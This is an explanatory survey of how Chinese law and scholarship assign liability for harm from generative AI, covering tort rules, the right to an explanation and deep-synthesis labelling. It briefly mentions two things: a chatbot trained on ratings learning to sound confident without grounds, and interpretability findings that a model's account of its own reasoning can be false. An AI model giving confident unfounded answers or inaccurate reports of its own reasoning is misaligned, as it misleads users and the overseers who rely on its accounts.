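# How Chinese Law and Philosophy Assign Responsibility for Harm Caused by Generative AI

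## The legal and philosophical terms, and who writes this scholarship

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video in answer to a request. It can harm people by inventing facts, imitating someone's voice or naming an innocent person as a criminal. China has no comprehensive statute on AI, so anyone who wants compensation for such harm must rely on general law, chiefly the Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2021. Chinese legal scholars disagree about how that law applies to output that no person wrote. Philosophers writing in Chinese ask whether anyone is responsible for a result that no person intended or foresaw.

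A hallucination is a false output that a model presents as fact. For example, a chatbot might give a user a deadline for claiming a refund that is a month too late, and the user might believe it and lose the money. Chinese courts have begun to rule on complaints about hallucinations. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) describes a December 2025 decision in which the Hangzhou Internet Court found that a chatbot's provider had taken reasonable care and was not liable.

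The developer, which trained the model, might be responsible for the lost refund. So might the generative AI provider, the company that offers the chatbot to users, whether or not it trained the model. The user could have checked the date, and under Article 1173 of the Code a court may reduce a defendant's liability when the injured person was also at fault. In other cases the user causes the harm, for instance by using AI to make a fake photograph of a neighbour. Wu (2026), in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, argues that even then the provider should not automatically escape liability.

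Under current Chinese law, the AI itself cannot be held responsible. In *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, the lawyer Sarah Zhao notes that the Supreme People's Court's guidance on AI cases, the 2026 Opinions, places responsibility on the people and organisations that develop, provide or use a system. It is also possible that nobody is held responsible and the user bears the loss. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when no person seems to meet the conditions for being responsible.

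### Three bases of liability

The seventh book of the National People's Congress' *Civil Code of China* (2020) covers torts, civil wrongs for which an injured person can sue without relying on a contract. Its general rule is fault liability. Under Article 1165, paragraph 1, anyone who through fault infringes another person's civil rights or interests, and so causes damage, is liable. The claimant must show that the defendant acted carelessly or deliberately.

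Presumed fault reverses that burden. Under paragraph 2 of the same article, the defendant is liable unless it proves that it was not at fault, but only where a statute creates the presumption. The Code's rules on schools illustrate the difference. When a child too young to have any legal capacity is hurt at a kindergarten, the kindergarten is liable under Article 1199 unless it proves that it fulfilled its duties of education and supervision, so it is liable if nobody can establish what happened. When an older child with limited capacity is hurt at school, Article 1200 requires the family to prove that the school failed in those duties, so the family's claim fails without that evidence.

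Strict liability applies regardless of fault, but Article 1166 again allows it only where a statute says so. Dou (2023), in *《民法典》侵权责任编体系化的成就与完善方向*, a study of how the drafters organised the tort book, attributes this caution to a choice of values, with freedom of action as the baseline and less reliance on rules that favour relief for the injured. Even if a judge thinks an ordinary user has no hope of finding out what went wrong inside an AI model, the judge cannot presume that the provider was at fault unless a statute provides for it.

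A claim under fault liability has four elements: a wrongful act, damage, causation and fault. Scholars dispute whether wrongfulness is a separate element. *《民法典》第1165条第1款(过错责任一般规定)评注*, a commentary on the fault rule, treats wrongfulness as a precondition of liability, but says it can explain either why damage deserves compensation or why conduct was faulty. On this reading, the remaining elements are compensable damage, faulty conduct and causation.

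Damage is already a difficult element for the user who lost a refund. The user lost money without any injury to body or belongings, which lawyers call pure economic loss. The commentary on this element raises several questions, including whether tort law compensates such a loss and where tort ends and breach of contract begins. The legislature added the words "causing damage" (造成损害) in Article 1165. The matching article of the earlier law lacked them, as the bilingual text in Private Law Theory's *English Translation of Tort Liability Law of P. R. China 2009* (2021) shows. At least one English version of the Code omits the words, but Wang's *English Translation of Book of Tort Liability of Civil Code of China* (2021) keeps them.

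Causation has a factual part, whether the user would have missed the deadline anyway, and a legal part, whether the loss is closely enough connected to the conduct. Foreseeability matters both to legal causation and to fault, which the commentary measures by what a reasonable person would have done. For fault, it is enough that a reasonable person would have foreseen some unreasonable damage of the kind, but for legal causation, the damage in the actual case must have been foreseeable. A provider that can hardly deny knowing its chatbot will sometimes give wrong dates can more plausibly deny that it could foresee this user relying on one without checking and losing this refund. In *论人工智能生成错误个人信息的侵权责任*, an article on AI-generated false personal information, Zhu (2026) singles out causation as especially hard to prove.

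Two other parts of the tort book often come up in arguments about AI. One is product liability, the main Chinese example of strict liability. Under Article 1202, a manufacturer is liable for damage caused by a defect in its product, however careful it was. The claimant must still prove the defect, and in a case about a chatbot must first persuade the court that the service is a product.

Articles 1194 to 1197 cover online services. When a user infringes someone's rights, the victim can notify the service provider, which must forward the notice and take measures such as deletion or blocking. If the provider fails to do so promptly, it shares liability for the damage added by the delay. A provider that knew or should have known of the infringement and took no such measures is jointly liable with the user.

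### Liability, administrative duty and moral responsibility

The Chinese word 责任 (*zeren*) can mean liability, duty or responsibility, and an article with the word in its title may be about any of them. Legal liability under the tort book is between the injured person and the defendant. A court decides it after the harm has occurred, and the usual remedy is compensation.

A company owes administrative duties to the state. In *生成式人工智能的智慧监管*, a study of how to regulate generative AI, Zhang and Zhang (2025) review the duties in the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which seven government departments issued in July 2023. Providers whose services can sway public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. All providers must run a complaints channel, and if they find users breaking the law with the service, they must take measures such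 as warnings or suspension and report the matter. The user with the lost refund could complain to a regulator under these rules, and the regulator might act against the provider, but the complaint would not bring the money back. But Zhao points out that a company's safeguards, technical records and handling of complaints may later affect how a court judges its liability.

Moral responsibility does not depend on a court or regulator. In *生成式人工智能的责任机制*, an article on mechanisms of responsibility for generative AI, Wang and Chen (2025) argue that everyone who helps develop or apply the technology shares responsibility before and during its use, as well as after harm. They ask companies to design for human dignity, explain their algorithms and teach the public about the technology's weaknesses. This responsibility is broader than liability in tort law, and too broad to decide a lawsuit, because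 it does not establish which party must pay compensation.

Western researchers who study misbehaving AI systems usually work in a different frame, alignment (价值对齐), which means making an AI system pursue the aims and respect the limits that people intend. Developers train a system towards a target they can measure, which may differ from what they want. For example, a chatbot trained to give answers that people rate highly may learn to sound certain without good grounds. In the case of the false deadline, an alignment researcher would ask why the model gave that date and what change in training or monitoring would prevent a repeat. Answering that question may not settle who should pay, and deciding who should pay may not explain the error. Wang and Chen come close to the alignment frame when they call the fit between AI and human goals the root difficulty. They quote the futurist Ray Kurzweil's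 warning that a system pursuing only a preset target, without regard to human intentions, will have unforeseen consequences.

### The ranks of Chinese rules

The legal force of a Chinese text on AI depends on who issued it. The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) sets the ranking. The constitution ranks highest, followed by statutes, such as the Civil Code, which the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes. Administrative regulations, which the State Council (the central government) issues, rank below statutes. Departmental rules (部门规章), which many English writers call departmental regulations, rank below administrative regulations.

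Ministries and some other agencies issue departmental rules. NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) explains that a 2023 amendment extended this power to other bodies named in national law, such as the State Cryptography Administration, a Communist Party body with only a nominal place in the state. The 2023 Interim Measures are a departmental rule. Under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, such a rule may not reduce citizens' rights or add to their obligations without a basis in a statute or a State Council regulation, decision or order. Article 11 reserves crimes and "the basic civil system" for statutes. A ministry that wanted AI companies to pay regardless of fault would therefore need the legislature to act.

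The Supreme People's Court issues judicial interpretations (司法解释) to explain how to apply particular statutory provisions, and the Supreme People's Procuratorate does the same for prosecutors' work. The issuing body must report each interpretation to the Standing Committee within 30 days. Under the court's own rules (Supreme People's Court, 2021), its interpretations have legal effect once its adjudication committee adopts them. It is unclear how far they bind anyone outside the courts, according to the Supreme People's Court Monitor (2021), a blog by the legal scholar Susan Finder.

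Scholars also argue about the limits of judicial interpretations. In *论司法解释的行权规则*, a study of the rules for using the court's power to issue them, Nie (2023) criticizes the Legislation Law for restraining the court too little and derives three limits from it and related texts. An interpretation may not create new rules on matters that Article 11 reserves for statutes, conflict with any statute, or be plainly inappropriate to the statute's purpose. If Nie is right, the court could not create strict liability for chatbots even through a judicial interpretation, its most formal kind of document.

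The 2026 Opinions are a judicial policy document, which is less formal than a judicial interpretation. The court usually titles such documents "opinions" (意见), which here does not mean a judgment in a case. Finder's account of the drafting, *Supreme People's Court's AI Policy Document* on Supreme People's Court Monitor, suggests that the court chose this form because it means its interpretations to last, so drafting them is often slow. Policy documents lack the force of law, and the court does not normally release drafts of them for public comment.

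Lawyers describe the effect of these policy documents in different ways. Zhao writes that they create no new law and guide courts in applying existing law. Supreme People's Court Monitor's *How the Supreme People's Court guides the court system through judicial documents* (2019) says that they set new legal rules, that lower courts carry out these rules in judgments, and that some of the documents' content later moves into interpretations and statutes. The two accounts are more compatible than they seem, because a policy document cannot change the Code, but a trial judge deciding what counts as fault in a chatbot case has strong reason to follow it.

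### Who writes the scholarship

University law reviews publish much of the legal argument. Renmin University's 法学家 (*The Jurist*) published Zhu's article in March 2026 and Zhou's *人工智能时代的过失犯论* (2026), on criminal negligence in the age of AI, in July. Zhu teaches at the Central University of Finance and Economics and Zhou at Tsinghua. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the state's main research body for these fields, is another centre of this scholarship. Its university's journal published work by Dou, a researcher at the academy's Institute of Law, and by Zhang and Zhang, one of whom directs the academy's Institute of Political Science.

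Authors outside law faculties ask different questions. Wang and Chen belong to schools of Marxism, which are university departments that teach and research the official ideology. They published in the social science journal of Beijing University of Technology. Philosophers of science and technology have their own journals, such as 自然辩证法研究 (*Studies in Dialectics of Nature*), and also write for policy audiences. Fudan University prepared *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a report on the risks and ethics of superintelligence, for a forum at the 2026 World AI Conference. The report lists advisers from the Academy of Social Sciences, Renmin University and East China Normal University, among others.

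The state funds a good deal of this work. Zhu's article comes out of a major National Social Science Fund project on the legal problems of generative AI. Wang and Chen have a grant from the same fund. Zhang and Zhang do too, but theirs is for research on "whole-process people's democracy", the official name for China's political system, and they have a second grant from the academy. Nie had money from the Ministry of Education. A grant is evidence of official interest in a subject, but much weaker evidence that the funder chose the conclusions.

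The policy documents and the scholarship share the premise that AI development should be balanced against protection from harm. The government says it aims to balance development with security, and the 2023 Interim Measures adopt equal weight for the two as a principle. Zhu begins from a balance between the healthy development of generative AI and the protection of citizens' rights. At the end of the argument, Zhu uses this balance to justify sharing the cost of a victim's compensation among providers and users when nobody can tell whose conduct produced the false statement. Zhou wants a test of criminal negligence that encourages innovation and still prevents major accidents. Judges use similar language. Dang (2026), in *China's top court says it treats AI cases with care*, reports that the Supreme People's Court told the legislature it had left the industry room to innovate and make mistakes.

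Authors who accept that premise still criticise the government's rules. Zhang and Zhang open with a quotation from Xi Jinping on AI as a strategic technology, but later fault the Interim Measures for not dividing powers among the departments that enforce them. They expect officials to concentrate on the easy problems and hesitate over the hard ones. Such criticism can reach the people who draft the rules. According to the Supreme People's Court Monitor, the court's drafters consulted scholars, local courts, industry and government departments while preparing the 2026 Opinions.

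Chinese-language work on these questions also comes from Taiwan. Taiwan has its own civil code, legislature and courts, so scholars there analyze a provider's fault under different code provisions, and neither the mainland Code nor the Supreme People's Court's guidance binds Taiwan's judges.

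## The algorithmic black box and the right to an explanation

The user who lost a refund can show a court the chatbot's answer and the real deadline, but will find it much harder to show why the chatbot gave the wrong date. Chinese authors call such a system an algorithmic black box (算法黑箱), meaning that outsiders cannot see the reasons for its outputs because of secrecy, technical complexity or both.

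The remedy for an algorithm's opacity depends on the cause. A court can order a company to hand over a secret formula, but it cannot obtain an explanation that nobody has. COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether an offender will reoffend, seems to be opaque mainly because of secrecy. *AI 可解釋性的法學意義及其實踐* (Huang, 2023), a Taiwanese study of what explainability means in law, cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's view that experts probably designed COMPAS from questionnaires. On that view, its maker could explain the program but keeps the weighting of the answers secret.

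A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is opaque even to its developer. It produces text piece by piece by calculating with billions of numbers (weights) that training has adjusted automatically, and no single weight is a rule about a particular subject, such as refund deadlines.

### What Article 24 lets a person demand

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, contains the closest thing in Chinese law to a right to an explanation. Article 24 covers automated decision-making, which the law defines as using a program to assess someone's habits, interests, finances, health or credit and then make a decision. Anyone who uses personal information in this way must keep the decision transparent and the result fair. If the decision has a "major impact" on a person's rights and interests, that person may demand an explanation and may refuse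 the decision if the program made it alone.

The article does not define a major impact or list what an explanation must contain. A rejected mortgage application would probably count as a major impact, unlike a badly chosen video recommendation. In *算法透明层次论*, a study of levels of algorithmic transparency, An (2023) finds the article too general and wants a judicial interpretation or departmental rule to supply the details.

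Article 24 probably does not help the user who lost the refund, because the chatbot stated a date but did not assess the user or decide the claim. Most complaints about hallucinations face the same difficulty, since they concern what a model stated rather than a decision it made about someone. If the shop had instead used a language model to read the user's purchase history and reject the claim as suspicious, the dispute would be about whether losing a refund is a major impact.

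Regulators have hesitated over how much transparency to require. An notes that they told companies in official guidance in September 2021 that algorithms should be transparent, and that the draft rules on recommendation algorithms were similar. The final rules, published that December, only encourage transparency. An also registered on the government's algorithm filing system and found that companies had to identify themselves and give basic information, but could leave the fields on the model and its training data blank.

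The Chinese disputes that An discusses give little guidance on how a court would apply the right. A lawyer sued the shopping platform Pinduoduo to make it disclose the algorithm behind a promotion in which users recruit friends to "slash" a price, and the case came before a court of first instance in January 2022. An cites the suit as a sign that shoppers fear being used merely to find customers, but draws no rule about Article 24 from it. The food-delivery company Meituan's algorithm reportedly set delivery times so short that riders took risks in traffic. An thinks a liability claim would have been hard to win, but Meituan disclosed and changed the algorithm to protect its reputation.

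Huang reviews cases involving public bodies in which foreign courts have faced the question more directly. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin judge had consulted a COMPAS score before sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison. The state's supreme court found no breach of due process, partly because Loomis could check the answers and public records behind the score. In 2017 a federal court in Texas considered a secret program that Houston's school district used to rate teachers and dismiss some of them. The court accepted that the program was a trade secret, but held that teachers needed a way to verify their scores. Neither court gave the affected people a right to the source code. In 2020 a court in The Hague objected that a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud gave no explanation, so people could not contest its reports and the court could not rule out discrimination.

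### Whether disclosure would help

Xu Feng (2019), in *人工智能算法黑箱的法律规制* (on regulating the black box), uses the example of robo-advisers, programs that choose investments for clients. A robo-adviser may favour products that earn its owner a commission, and a client who cannot see how it ranks products cannot tell. Xu Feng still argues that algorithms should stay secret by default, with disclosure only in exceptional cases. One reason is that competitors might copy a published strategy, and if many investors then bought and sold together, market swings would grow. Another is that most clients could not read the code.

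The exceptions are algorithms with a monopoly, which leave people little choice, and algorithms that provide general public services with public money. Someone who suspects discrimination could also ask a judge to examine an algorithm without making it public.

Even where the law requires disclosure, Xu Feng would have companies publish a short summary of the algorithm and keep the code private. The summary would cover the algorithm's assumptions, logic, functions, designer, risks and any major changes. Under American guidance, for example, firms should explain the theory behind a robo-adviser and warn that it may rebalance an account without regard to market conditions, which is information a client can use.

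Users could learn from a similar account of a chatbot that it predicts likely text and sometimes invents dates. The user with the refund might then have checked the date. But the account could not explain why the model gave this particular date, because a language model has no short decision rule that its developer could write down. Xu Feng also proposes testing systems before they reach the market, as South Korea arranged for robo-advisers in 2016. This suits language models better, because a tester can count wrong dates without knowing what causes them.

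In *算法透明原则的迷思*, Shen (2019) criticizes transparency as a general principle, arguing that disclosure is often neither feasible nor necessary. It can conflict with national security, privacy or trade secrets, and it can help people cheat. Google once published its criteria for ranking search results, but became secretive after websites used them to push poor pages up the rankings. Shen accepts that publishing the code of voting machines would do little harm, since voters cannot change the result by knowing how the machine counts. The objection about cheating is therefore strongest where people can gain from knowing the rule.

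Shen's doubts about necessity start with the fact that disclosing an algorithm does not make it understandable. Ordinary people and judges cannot read code, and a company can bury the important parts under irrelevant material. Even the engineers behind AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, could not explain each of its moves. Publishing code also does not guarantee that anyone will notice a fault. The Heartbleed security flaw went undetected for two years in software whose code was public.

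Much of this is true of language models. Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, but reading the weights does not show why the model got a date wrong. Shen's argument that disclosure quickly goes out of date, because a machine-learning system keeps changing as it runs, fits chatbots less well. It applies to a video feed that adjusts after every click, but a chatbot's weights usually stay fixed until the next version. If the provider saves the version, the instructions it gave the model and any documents the model used, an expert can put the refund question to the same system months later.

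Shen prefers to hold companies accountable after harm occurs. The model is American litigation over file-sharing software, in which judges came to care less about whether a program used a central server and more about whether its distributor had contributed to copyright infringement. Even if nobody publishes the code, courts still need some access to information inside the company, because its records contain much of the evidence of carelessness.

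An replies that Shen treats transparency only as a tool, and so assumes that another tool can replace it. An argues that knowing how a decision was made also protects a person's freedom and dignity. Loan applicants who don't know why a bank's program rejected their application cannot prepare a better one, and may feel like objects in someone else's system.

Shen and An draw opposite lessons from the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. Shen cites them as proof that transparency cannot prevent an algorithm from failing. An points out that the pilots' manual did not mention the automatic anti-stall system. An has the better argument, since the crashes are weak evidence against transparency if the pilots lacked the information they needed.

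An would vary the legal force of transparency duties according to their purpose. Duties that protect dignity should bind companies more tightly than those that mainly help with proof or improve the software, which can be soft. Where a duty depends on technical detail, the law should set the procedure and leave some freedom over the content. The table applies this scheme to the refund chatbot.

| Kind of rule | Duties that An puts here | What the company must do | Effect on the refund chatbot |
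|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | Choosing transparent models, publishing code | Comply or give reasons for not complying | The provider explains why it used a language model instead of a simple lookup of refund rules |
| Neutral | Explanations, filing, impact assessments, audits | Follow a fixed procedure, with some freedom over technical content | If the right applies, the provider must answer in time and justify any refusal |
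| Rigid | Telling people that an algorithm is in use and what its risks are | Comply without exception | The provider tells users that AI wrote the answer and that it may be wrong |

The rigid duty is the easiest to apply to a language model, and China's rules on labelling generated content already impose something similar. The right to an explanation is harder to apply. An's proposal would let companies refuse to describe a whole model, but would normally make them tell people why they got a result and what would have changed it. A bank can answer by changing one detail of an application, such as income, and checking whether the program then accepts it. With a chatbot, an expert can reword the question and see whether the date changes. That may show which words affected the answer, but not where the false date came from.

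Some evidence suggests that the public cares about transparency. *公众人工智能价值敏感性的测度解析* (Zhang Xueyi, Zhou Zhou and Zheng Yuhan, 2025) reports on 1,052 valid responses to a 2023 online questionnaire. Respondents rated nine values connected with AI, and the average ratings fell between 3.48 and 3.79 out of 5. In a statistical model, the rating for transparency had the strongest association with a general measure of sensitivity to AI's values, followed by the ratings for algorithmic fairness, job protection and clear responsibility for harm.

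That order ranks statistical associations and does not show which value people considered most important. The sample was also not random, because the researchers relied partly on convenience sampling and on respondents who recruited others. The survey supports the modest claim that these respondents took both transparency and responsibility seriously.

Xu Meng (2026), in *在伦理之前*, a philosophical article on the defects of machine learning, thinks that critics often ask for the impossible. Xu sees opacity, like dependence on data, as an innate technical defect that exists before any ethical question arises. Training adjusts huge numbers of parameters in ways people cannot follow, and large teams build systems that no single member fully understands. Xu therefore thinks it is too harsh to blame developers for opacity, and that ethics should deal with the consequences.

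The argument works better for complexity than for secrecy. Xu Meng includes trade secrets among the ethically neutral causes of opacity, but a company chooses to keep a secret. It also chooses where to use a system it cannot explain. Even if nobody could have made the refund chatbot's model transparent, the shop could have prevented the chatbot from answering questions about deadlines.

Along these lines, Xu Meng proposes "envelopment", an idea from the philosopher Scott Robbins, which means limiting a system's setting, inputs and outputs so that it stays safe even if nobody can explain it. The shop could make its chatbot copy deadlines from an official list and send all other questions about dates to an employee. A general-purpose chatbot is much harder to confine because people use it for almost anything.

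Huang favors explanations that a person could use. These would answer seven questions, including why the model gave this result and not another, when its results are reliable, which factor mattered most and how to correct an error. Huang considers source code and complete lists of weights unusable for this purpose, and also rejects a simpler model built to imitate the original, since it may misrepresent how the original works. Huang argues that public bodies should at least disclose a summary of the training data, the type of model, the most important factors and the model's measured performance.

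An explainable model can be nearly as accurate as an opaque one. Huang compares programs that predicted which parent would win custody in Taiwanese judgments. A neural network was right in 98.8% of cases and a decision tree in 95.2%, but only the tree could show which factors mattered most.

This standard is harder to apply to generated text. In August 2023 Taiwan's Judicial Yuan, which administers the courts, announced a generative system to draft judgments in cases of unsafe driving and of assisting fraud. The Judicial Yuan could publish the system's error rate and describe its training data, but it would have more trouble naming the most important factors because a generative model, unlike a custody model, does not work from a fixed list of factors.

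### What opacity does to liability

The user with the lost refund has to prove fault and causation with little more than the conversation, while the provider has the test results, earlier complaints and records of how it set up the model. Court orders to produce training records, which the 2026 Opinions address, can reduce this imbalance.

Much of the evidence about fault concerns the provider's conduct. A court can ask whether the provider tested refund questions, whether it warned people to check and whether other users had reported wrong dates, without anyone having to explain the model's calculations. Shen discusses similar principles from the Association for Computing Machinery, an American professional body. They hold organisations responsible for their algorithms' decisions, even if the organisations cannot explain how the algorithms reached them.

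Causation is a bigger problem. The user must show that the chatbot would probably have given the right date if the provider had been careful. Suppose an expert asks the saved version of the chatbot the same question 100 times and gets 30 wrong dates. The expert then adds the safeguard that the provider allegedly should have used, repeats the test, and gets only three. The safeguard prevents about nine in ten errors, which is good evidence that its absence caused this one. But the test is possible only if the provider kept that version, and the judge must be willing to draw a conclusion about one answer from a hundred others.

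Article 69 of the Personal Information Protection Law presumes fault when a company causes harm by mishandling personal information. If a bank's program rejected a borrower because it had counted a stranger's debts as the borrower's, the bank would have to prove that it was not at fault, which may be difficult if it does not understand its own program. The borrower would still have to prove the infringement, the damage and the causal link. This rule does not help the refund user, because the loss did not come from the handling of personal information.

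An suggests product liability as another route. If a business does not tell consumers about an algorithm or its risks, a court could treat the missing warning as a defect and hold the business liable regardless of fault. An applies this to braking accidents in Tesla cars, arguing that the company did not adequately explain the risks of one-pedal driving. The claimant would have to prove that the warning was inadequate, which is easier than proving what went wrong inside the software. The refund user would have difficulty using this route because a chatbot may not count as a product and many chatbots already carry a warning.

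An would add punitive damages if the business knew of the risk. But Article 1207 of the Civil Code allows punitive damages for defective products only when they cause death or serious harm to health, so a lost refund would not qualify.

Wei Chao (2024) argues that a black box does not excuse a manufacturer from criminal liability. The Criminal Law leaves room for this view, since negligence under Article 15 includes carelessly failing to foresee a harmful result that one should have foreseen. Article 16 excludes criminal liability for results from causes that a person could not foresee. A carmaker may be unable to predict which calculation in its driving software will fail, but if it knows that the software sometimes misses obstacles, it can foresee a collision. The excuse is more convincing when careful testing did not reveal the type of failure and nobody had reported it before.

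### The European right and interpretability research

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) raised the same question about what people can demand. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The words "explanation of the decision" appear only in the preamble, which is not binding. Huang describes the resulting dispute between scholars who derived a right to an explanation from the regulation as a whole and those who thought a company only had to describe its system in general terms before it made a decision.

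The EU's Court of Justice settled much of what the right to an explanation requires in February 2025, in a case involving the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused someone a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce the result. Showing how different personal data would have changed the outcome might be enough, but providing a complex formula would not. A company that claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

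This ruling is close to Huang's view that an explanation must be useful to the person who receives it. It departs from Xu Feng's presumption of secrecy, although both let a judge examine what the public cannot see. The Chinese right may be wider in one respect than the European right, which chiefly concerns decisions that a system makes without meaningful human involvement. Article 24 uses the word "solely" for the right to refuse a decision but not for the right to an explanation, so a Chinese borrower could argue for an explanation even if a bank employee had approved the program's recommendation. However, Article 24 itself does not specify what an explanation must contain, whereas the European court now has.

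A court cannot make a company explain what its engineers do not know. Interpretability researchers try to supply that knowledge by studying the calculations inside a model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced some of the steps one of its models took to produce answers. Their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

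The researchers also found that a chatbot's account of how it reached an answer can be wrong. When they asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools, which involves carrying the one. Inside the model, they found one path that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out the last digit. If a provider answered a request for an explanation by passing on the chatbot's own account, the explanation could therefore be clear but false.

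Xu Meng wrote in 2026 that people still cannot fully understand such models with current technology, and that many researchers now prefer to build models that people can understand from the start. A bank can often use an understandable model for credit decisions, so it is reasonable to expect the bank to explain them. Nobody has an understandable model that can hold an open-ended conversation, so for chatbots it is more realistic to require providers to test them, keep records and restrict their use where a wrong answer would do serious harm.

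## Deep synthesis: rules on faked faces and voices, and the cloned voice case

Rules on deep synthesis (深度合成) took effect in China on 10 January 2023 and require many companies to assess their generators and keep records of their use. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, issued the *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022) together with the ministries for industry and public security. The rules define deep synthesis as the use of generative algorithms to make text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. Their examples include face-swapping, speech generation, music generation, image enhancement and question-answering, so they also cover the chatbot that gave the wrong refund deadline.

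English writers usually speak of "deepfakes", a word that implies deception, while "deep synthesis" names a technology with lawful uses. *New Chinese deep synthesis rules attempt to stamp out deep fakes* (2022), a notice from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, presented the provisions as a crackdown. In the Han Kun law firm's guide *虚拟数字人系列之六*, Duan, Xu and Wang (2022) call deep synthesis a key technology for making virtual digital humans, the computer-generated characters that companies create and market. In the state science newspaper report *New Regulation on AI-generated Content*, Chen and Cui (2025) credit the technology with economic growth and richer online content before discussing misinformation.

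The regulator had already chosen the term "deep synthesis" by January 2022, when it published the draft translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022). Earlier Chinese rules had dealt with such content only in general terms, according to Duan and colleagues. The term affects who has to comply, because a rule against deepfakes would apply to deceptive recordings, but the provisions apply even to a dubbing service whose actors have all agreed to the use of their voices.

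In *生成式人工智能使用者注意义务的规范来源*, an article on what users of generative AI owe to others, Liu Chengwei and Ma Ruicong (2025) call the technology 深度合成, "deep synthesis". They use 深度伪造, literally "deep forgery", for output that people may mistake for a real person, object or event.

### Duties of companies and users

Suppose a dubbing app reads any text aloud in a voice the user chooses, using a model rented from a software company. Under the provisions, the app's operator is the service provider, the software company is a technical supporter (技术支持者) and the person who makes the recording is the user.

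Most of the duties fall on the provider. It must verify users' identities, for example by mobile phone or identity card number, and may not let unverified users publish anything through the service. It must review what users put in and what the system produces, either automatically or by hand. If it finds illegal or harmful content, it must deal with the content, keep a record, report to the authorities and act against the user, for instance by issuing a warning or closing the account. If it finds people using the service to spread false information, it must correct that information.

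Article 14 requires the provider and the technical supporter only to prompt the user to inform the person whose image or voice is being edited and obtain that person's separate consent. IAPP described a stricter duty, reporting that companies had to obtain consent before editing. If someone uploads a neighbour's voice, the app may comply with Article 14 by showing a reminder, even if the user ignores it.

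Both companies must carry out or commission a security assessment of any tool that generates or edits faces or voices. If the service can sway public opinion or mobilise people, they must also file with the regulator and display the filing number. App stores must check these assessments and filings.

A regulator that finds a serious security risk can tell a company to stop registering new users. Article 22 refers to other laws and regulations for penalties. The provisions contain no right to compensation, so someone whose voice an app has cloned must sue under the Civil Code.

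### Visible labels and metadata

The provisions require a technical mark on everything a service generates and a conspicuous label on content that might confuse the public, such as an imitated voice or a swapped face. The regulator and three other departments added the details in measures that took effect on 1 September 2025. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) provides these measures in English.

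The visible label for a recording can be a sound, either a spoken notice or a distinctive rhythm, at the beginning, middle or end. The provider can instead put a notice in the app, but a recording that users can download must contain the label itself. A video needs a notice on its opening screen and around the player.

The provider must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata, the descriptive information at the start of a file. This label identifies the content as generated and gives the provider's name or code and a reference number. The measures encourage digital watermarks but do not require them. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438—2025, specifies how to make the labels. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* says such standards have almost the same authority as laws and regulations.

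When someone uploads the recording to a video site, the site must check the metadata for a hidden label. If it finds one, it tells viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no label but the uploader declares the use of AI, it tells them the content may be AI-generated. If there is neither, but the site detects signs of generation, it marks the content as suspected AI-generated material. In all three cases the site adds its own name or code to the metadata so that investigators can trace where the file has been.

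Some users have good reasons to want a file without a visible label, such as a film-maker who would not want a spoken notice in the middle of a scene. Article 9 lets the provider supply such a file if the user agreement sets out the user's labelling duties and the provider keeps records for at least six months. Liu and Ma read this article as leaving the final choice about visible labels to the user. That reading goes further than the text, because Article 10 still requires users to declare generated content and label it when they publish it on a platform.

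The system is easy to evade. Anyone can play the recording aloud and record it again, which produces a file without the original metadata. If the uploader then doesn't disclose that the recording is AI-generated, the site has to rely on detection. *Challenges and Responses of Generative Artificial Intelligence to the Governance of Online Information Content* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a report from Renmin University's law school, cites an experiment in which people distinguished real from generated images only about 62% of the time. The report adds that software can mistake human writing for AI output and often misses generated text that someone has edited. Yang, Li and colleagues don't think the results are certain enough yet to serve as legal proof.

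The Beijing Internet Court's *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), a collection of eight of its AI cases, includes a lawsuit over a post wrongly flagged as partly AI-written. The platform hid the post, roughly 200 characters on holiday jobs and learning to drive, and banned its author, Tang, from posting for a day. The court accepted that the platform could enforce its own labelling rule, but held that the platform had broken its contract with Tang because it could not explain its finding.

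Authors can normally show drafts or source files, but the court did not expect Tang to have them for something written on the spot. The platform produced only its algorithm's filing information, which the court could not connect to the dispute. Its human reviewers had looked for very obvious human emotion, a standard the court found unscientific and unpersuasive. The court ordered the platform to restore the post and delete the record of the violation.

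Scholars disagree about how much labels achieve. In Global Times' *China releases notice requiring AI-generated content be properly labelled*, the legal scholar Li Zonghui says that labels can effectively prevent deepfakes and deter fraud. Liu and Ma more cautiously regard labelling as a precondition for dealing with infringement and false information, and warn that users may gain more in the short term by refusing to label. They add that a labelled pornographic fake still harms the person it depicts. Labels work best when the harm depends on deception and the person who made the content has not tried to remove them. They are therefore more useful for a political parody that viewers might mistake for news than for a fraudulent phone call.

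### Administrative breaches as evidence of fault

Suppose a fraudster uses the dubbing app to imitate a man's voice, and his mother sends money after hearing the recording. The app's operator had neither labelled the recording nor filed with the regulator. The mother sues the operator under Article 1165, which requires her to prove fault.

Liu and Ma argue that the court should compare the operator's conduct with what others in its position should do, without investigating its state of mind. Rules such as the labelling measures then help to define careful conduct. Liu and Ma cite a 2024 copyright judgment in which the Guangzhou Internet Court found a provider at fault because it had not labelled its output.

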